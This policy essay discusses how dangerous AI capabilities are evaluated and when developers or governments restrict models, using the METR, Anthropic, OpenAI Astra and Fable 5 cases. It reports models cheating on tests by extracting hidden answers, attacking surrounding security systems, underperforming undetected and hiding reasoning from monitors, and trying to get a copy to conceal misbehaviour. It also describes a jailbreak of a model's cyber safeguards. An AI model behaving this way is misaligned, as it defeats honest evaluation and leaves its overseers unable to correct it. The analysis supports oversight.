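Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and 5 times would add significant risk. The trial's result of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the capability for which its policy required stricter safeguards. The statistics support that caution. If the reported margin of 13 points is the spread of individual scores, a rough 95 per cent interval for the uplift, with nine people per group, is 1.7 to 3.7. The same trial would have fallen far short if Anthropic had needed proof that the uplift exceeded 2.8.

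### Three estimates for one model

The evidence is no easier to interpret when the test involves only a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task a model can handle. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it works for two hours.

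In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated often, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

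| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

None of these treatments is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. If it could have, but cheated because that was easier, the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. Counting cheating as success conflates finding a flaw in a test with writing the software the task requires, though a regulator worried about hacking might care more about the ability to find flaws. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. METR (2026) had enlarged its set in January to 228 tasks, of which only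 31 would take a person eight hours or more. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a law restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit under METR's usual scoring and above it under the other two methods. Even with a precise limit, whether the law applied to a model could still depend on who decides what counts as success.

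METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference is reasonable, but it relies largely on evidence other than METR's own measurement, and some of that evidence came from the developer.

### What a fair disclosure would say

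A developer could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which follows METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader would have concluded that the model was unremarkable, without knowing that a different scoring rule multiplied the result by more than 20.

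A fair report would give all three estimates with their intervals, explain how the testers identified cheating, say that none of the estimates is reliable enough to settle the matter, and state what the overall conclusion is based on. METR's post does nearly all of this. It also discloses that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

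Active Site ran the laboratory trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the models gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure but that the other results suggest a positive trend. It would be misleading to say instead that "AI gives novices no advantage", which treats a weak test as proof of absence, or that "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful", which hides both the uncertainty and the main result. A developer citing the trial today should add that it had little power to detect a doubling of the odds and that the models in it are old.

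Reporting every analysis also protects readers from selective ones. Among participants who attended nearly every session, those with models did significantly better at one of the tasks: 80 per cent succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without. Under a one-study rule like OSHA's old one, that result might have been enough for a warning. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests. Even if the models were useless, four independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 19 per cent of the time. Readers can take this into account only if the report includes the other three tasks.

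### Errors that a threshold must allow for

Both examples contain errors that a larger sample would not remove. One is weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. In the laboratory trial, participants had only four hours of training with LLMs, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image for advice. Determined attackers might learn to use the models better, and Righetti points out that other companies may later build tools that make a model more useful. But on the one task where the researchers checked, participants who used the models more did not do better, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

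Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a model deliberately performs badly on a test for dangerous abilities, a negative result is weak evidence that it lacks them. In the earlier example, the test detected nine out of ten real hazards, and a negative result lowered the probability of a hazard from 0.1 to 0.012, too low to justify even the label. If dangerous models hid their ability half the time, the same test would detect only 45 per cent of real hazards. A negative result would then lower the probability only to 0.064, which would still justify the label.

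METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because a model that misbehaves so openly is probably not hiding something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This is plausible, but it makes the evidence hard to use in a rule. If good behaviour may be a sign of concealment, no result from this kind of test can show that a model is safe. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to judge this, which an ordinary pre-release test does not give them.

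Developers run or pay for much of the testing, which is another source of error. Anthropic designed its written trial, set the limits and interpreted the result, but hired the consultancy Deloitte to grade the plans. It withheld some sensitive biology results from the public but shared its full assessment with outside testers. The laboratory trial was more independent, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The more common problem may be that developers do not run such trials at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven leading developers, with a human uplift trial.

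Some errors make a test overstate danger. The laboratory trial supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and it split the work into separate tasks. In some of Anthropic's computer-based biology tests, models scored well by finding published answers instead of working them out. The safety margin therefore has to be set for each test, because the same margin would be too small for some tests and needlessly strict for others.

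Cheaper tests, such as multiple-choice biology exams, are becoming less useful for ruling out danger. A low score is reassuring because a model that knows less biology than a student is unlikely to help an attacker much. But Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published tests of this kind. A model with a perfect score may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work, but showing that requires other evidence that is harder to get.

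Laboratory trials are the natural replacement, but they take too long to run before every release. Righetti says this one cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, while developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes running such trials about twice a year on several models together and using the results to check the quicker tests. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the evidence for those models has to be gathered before release.

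### Making developers state their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, they ask whether the developer has considered all the relevant threats, whether a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task, and whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. They would let developers withhold details that might help an attacker.

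For the laboratory trial, such a list might include the assumptions that novices are the people to worry about, that nobody can bypass the trial's tasks by an easier path, and that four hours of training is enough to show what the models can do. Experts could challenge each of these without repeating the experiment. The first is doubtful because the trial did not test whether models help trained biologists, who need much less help to become dangerous. Writing such a list takes little effort, so a government needs very little evidence before requiring one.

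Barnett and Thiergart also want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate, and for high-risk systems they would require a very high probability that the assumptions hold. This requirement restricts development and puts the burden of proof on the developer. They think that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own. Strict enforcement would therefore halt such systems even if every test result were reassuring. That might be right if the possible harm is large enough, but it needs the same defence as any other restriction. A government could require developers to publish their assumptions now and decide separately what to do when a developer cannot justify one.

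## How developers decide to restrict a model

Developers have often added safeguards to a model on evidence that would not have been enough for OSHA to tighten its benzene limit. They used a rule-out standard, under which safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, even if no one has shown that it is probably dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, although the developer also supplies the evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

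### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed stricter safeguards if it had reached certain capability thresholds, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below them". *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. Anthropic explained in a longer report that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. A written trial on weapons planning left the same doubt because it measured an uplift just under Anthropic's limit.

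Taken literally, this standard would require ASL-3 for every model, because no test can prove that a capability is absent. But Anthropic had decided that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, so it must have accepted some chance of being wrong. The announcement gives no figure for that chance.

The safeguards included separate AI systems called classifiers, which monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers needed some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions, but customers could use Opus 4 for almost everything else. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, protected the model's weights from theft.

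Under the cost model, weak evidence can be enough to justify a measure like this. In the EU example, the filter is better than the label when the probability of a real hazard is above about 0.036, and better than the restriction when it is below 0.9. A developer that can't tell whether the probability is 0.05 or 0.5 should install the filter either way, so it has little reason to wait for more evidence. This argument does not apply to keeping the model off the market, which costs ten times as much in the example.

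Anthropic gave two other reasons for acting early. It could test and improve the safeguards before it definitely needed them, and it could remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical when they pass certain thresholds. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI gave this rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI used almost the same wording about GPT-5. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that the company wasn't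 sure ChatGPT agent could help a novice, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards made the model refuse suspicious prompts and sent potentially unsafe requests to experts for review.

In February 2026 OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but could not "rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough".

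These statements justify the safeguards, but outsiders can learn little from them about the danger. A developer can lack definitive evidence of a hazard when its probability is 0.9 as well as when it is 0.05. Jeffrey would have wanted OpenAI to publish the probability instead.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, praised the ChatGPT agent rating as a precaution that other developers should copy. That seems right as a judgment about the safeguards. But a rating that OpenAI gives whenever it is unsure will soon apply to nearly every new model, and it will then no longer help anyone tell more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. By February 2026, the company was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models".

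### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 are the best-documented case, because the company explained itself four times in four weeks.

| Date | OpenAI's conclusion | Main evidence | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | A few days of preliminary tests, and expert assessments | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
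| 18 August | The same | The same, plus the Hugging Face breach | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, but the safeguards are adequate | Working attacks on well-defended software; tests of the safeguards | Announced limits on who could use the strongest cyber functions |
| 3 September | Astra is ready for release | The same, with fuller safety results | Released the model with those limits |

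A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and work out how to exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It paused the non-compliant work at once. By comparison, OSHA took nine years to get from its first attempt at a benzene limit of 1 ppm to one that lasted.

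OpenAI paused training for more than one reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra was not involved. The company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and it reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems.

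By September OpenAI had much better evidence of the danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

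A working attack is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it demonstrates the capability directly. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have generalised from these examples.

OpenAI relaxed its restrictions just as the evidence of danger became stronger. This can make sense, because the evidence about the safeguards had changed too. Suppose that in early August there was a 50 per cent chance that the hazard was real, that a real hazard would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that OpenAI could not count on its safeguards at all. Releasing the model would then have meant an expected harm of 500 units. If by September the hazard was certain but the safeguards removed 90 per cent of the harm, the expected harm would have fallen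 to 100 units.

The case for release therefore depends on how good the safeguards are, and the evidence for that is weaker. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring, which these figures leave out.

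OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, as its agents had done in the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the breach conditions, and Astra never did. METR had said that a result close to this one might worry it more than open cheating, because a model that misbehaves much less may have learned to avoid detection.

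There is some evidence that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without being caught. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. It also reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to do so and to evade the monitors. Because the model was following instructions, this doesn't show that it would do the same unprompted, but it makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. On 9 September, when customers had been using Astra for six days, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

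OpenAI applied different standards to the danger and to the safeguards. In August, it stopped work because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. In September, it released Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", although it could not rule out that the model would evade its monitors. A rule-out standard determines when a developer needs safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether they are good enough.

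The remaining restriction applied more to users than to the model. The released version refused advanced cyber requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for that work. OpenAI planned to add more people through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Giving defenders access keeps some of the benefits that a complete ban would lose, because they need to find the same flaws as attackers.

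OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had observed the failure it was worried about, so it did not need a rule-out standard. Holding the model back was also less disruptive than holding back the original Astra would have been, because customers could keep using the original.

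### When the government suspended Fable 5

The US government has also restricted a model on limited evidence, and it had much more trouble defending the decision. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

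Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

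Anthropic had accepted "could not rule out" as a reason to add safeguards to Opus 4, but now it wanted the government to have firmer evidence. These positions are compatible because adding a filter is far less disruptive than recalling a model. Anthropic was probably also right that nobody can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a government that required developers to rule out jailbreaks would effectively ban frontier models.

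The two sides disagree about what the evidence showed. It came from Amazon researchers, who had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak added almost no risk, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had defeated the main safeguard, finding a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

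The government has said little to settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the department had the authority. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals, and letting someone query a model may not count as exporting it. Someone sued within 11 days.

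The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If weaker models really could do the same things, the classifier disrupted this work with almost no benefit. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department cited Anthropic's promises to cooperate when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises.

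Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score would depend on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. An agreed score could give governments a threshold for acting, which neither side had in June.

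### Why the rule suits companies better than governments

A developer can act sooner than a regulator because it already has the evidence. OpenAI acted on Astra within days of seeing the test results, while an outside regulator would first have had to learn that the tests existed and then ask for the results. A government that applied a rule-out standard without access to the tests would have to restrict every model whose developer stayed silent. That may be a good way to make developers hand over their results, but it would not show which models are dangerous.

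Companies can also reverse their decisions easily. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, as soon as the new security requirements were in place, without a hearing. The FDA, by contrast, took three years to lift most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone. Governments are sometimes faster. The Commerce Department reversed itself on Fable 5 in 18 days, but it did so through private letters to a single company, and members of Congress from both parties objected to making policy that way.

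A company that restricts its own model rarely has to justify the decision in court. It needs no finding of significant risk, and it may treat its newest model more strictly than a rival would. A government agency generally has to give reasons that a judge can review. Even in the EU, where precaution has a firmer legal basis, regulators cannot demand zero risk, though a company can demand it of its own models.

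A company with these advantages may still not be cautious enough. The developer loses money when it restricts a model, while other people bear most of the harm if it does not. A rule-out standard partly corrects for this incentive, but only while the company follows it.

### Judging one's own case

The developer chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the safeguards meet it. Outsiders can check very little of this. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's disclosures, points out that the company's standard for securing High models is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

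A provisional rating also leaves unclear what the company has committed to. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses the company of changing an earlier promise around the time of Opus 4. One reader replied that Anthropic might not technically have broken the promise, because it had only treated the model as if it had reached the ASL-3 threshold. If a promise takes effect once a model "reaches" a threshold, a company can adopt the safeguards as a precaution, never determine that the model has reached the threshold, and so never trigger the promise. The promise would close this gap if it applied whenever the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

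Companies can also change the rule itself. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause prevents little harm and may set that company back a lot. In the cost model, e is then low and the threshold for pausing is high. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead, which is no easier to check than its estimate of the danger.

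In August, while deciding what to do about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework too. It said the revision would build on the current version, and the measures it had just taken were stricter than before. Still, a company that revises its rules while applying them can adjust the rules to fit its decision.

Findings that a model is below a threshold need the most scrutiny, because they let the developer avoid further safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, for known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. The CB-1 finding is easier to believe because it goes against the company's commercial interest. The strength of the CB-2 finding depends heavily on whether Anthropic ruled the capability out or only found no proof of it.

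Developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI reported that Astra had become harder to monitor, which is some evidence that companies don't publish only flattering results. But readers learned of this finding on the day of release, too late to influence the decision to release the model, and they can't know which other results the company left out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding. He promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

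An outside auditor could help against selective disclosure, as in the example of the missing trial, and could check whether OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its security controls. An auditor would help less where the rule itself is weak. For example, an auditor can confirm that Anthropic followed its current policy, but not that a company without a significant lead should be free to carry on.

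Each company can also leave the accord when an audit becomes inconvenient, which is when the audit would matter most. California's SB 53 may make that a little harder. A large developer that publicly cites an audit as evidence that its catastrophic risks are under control could face a penalty if the audit never happened or found the opposite. To impose it, California would still have to learn what the auditor found, and SB 53 does not require the company to publish the auditor's report.
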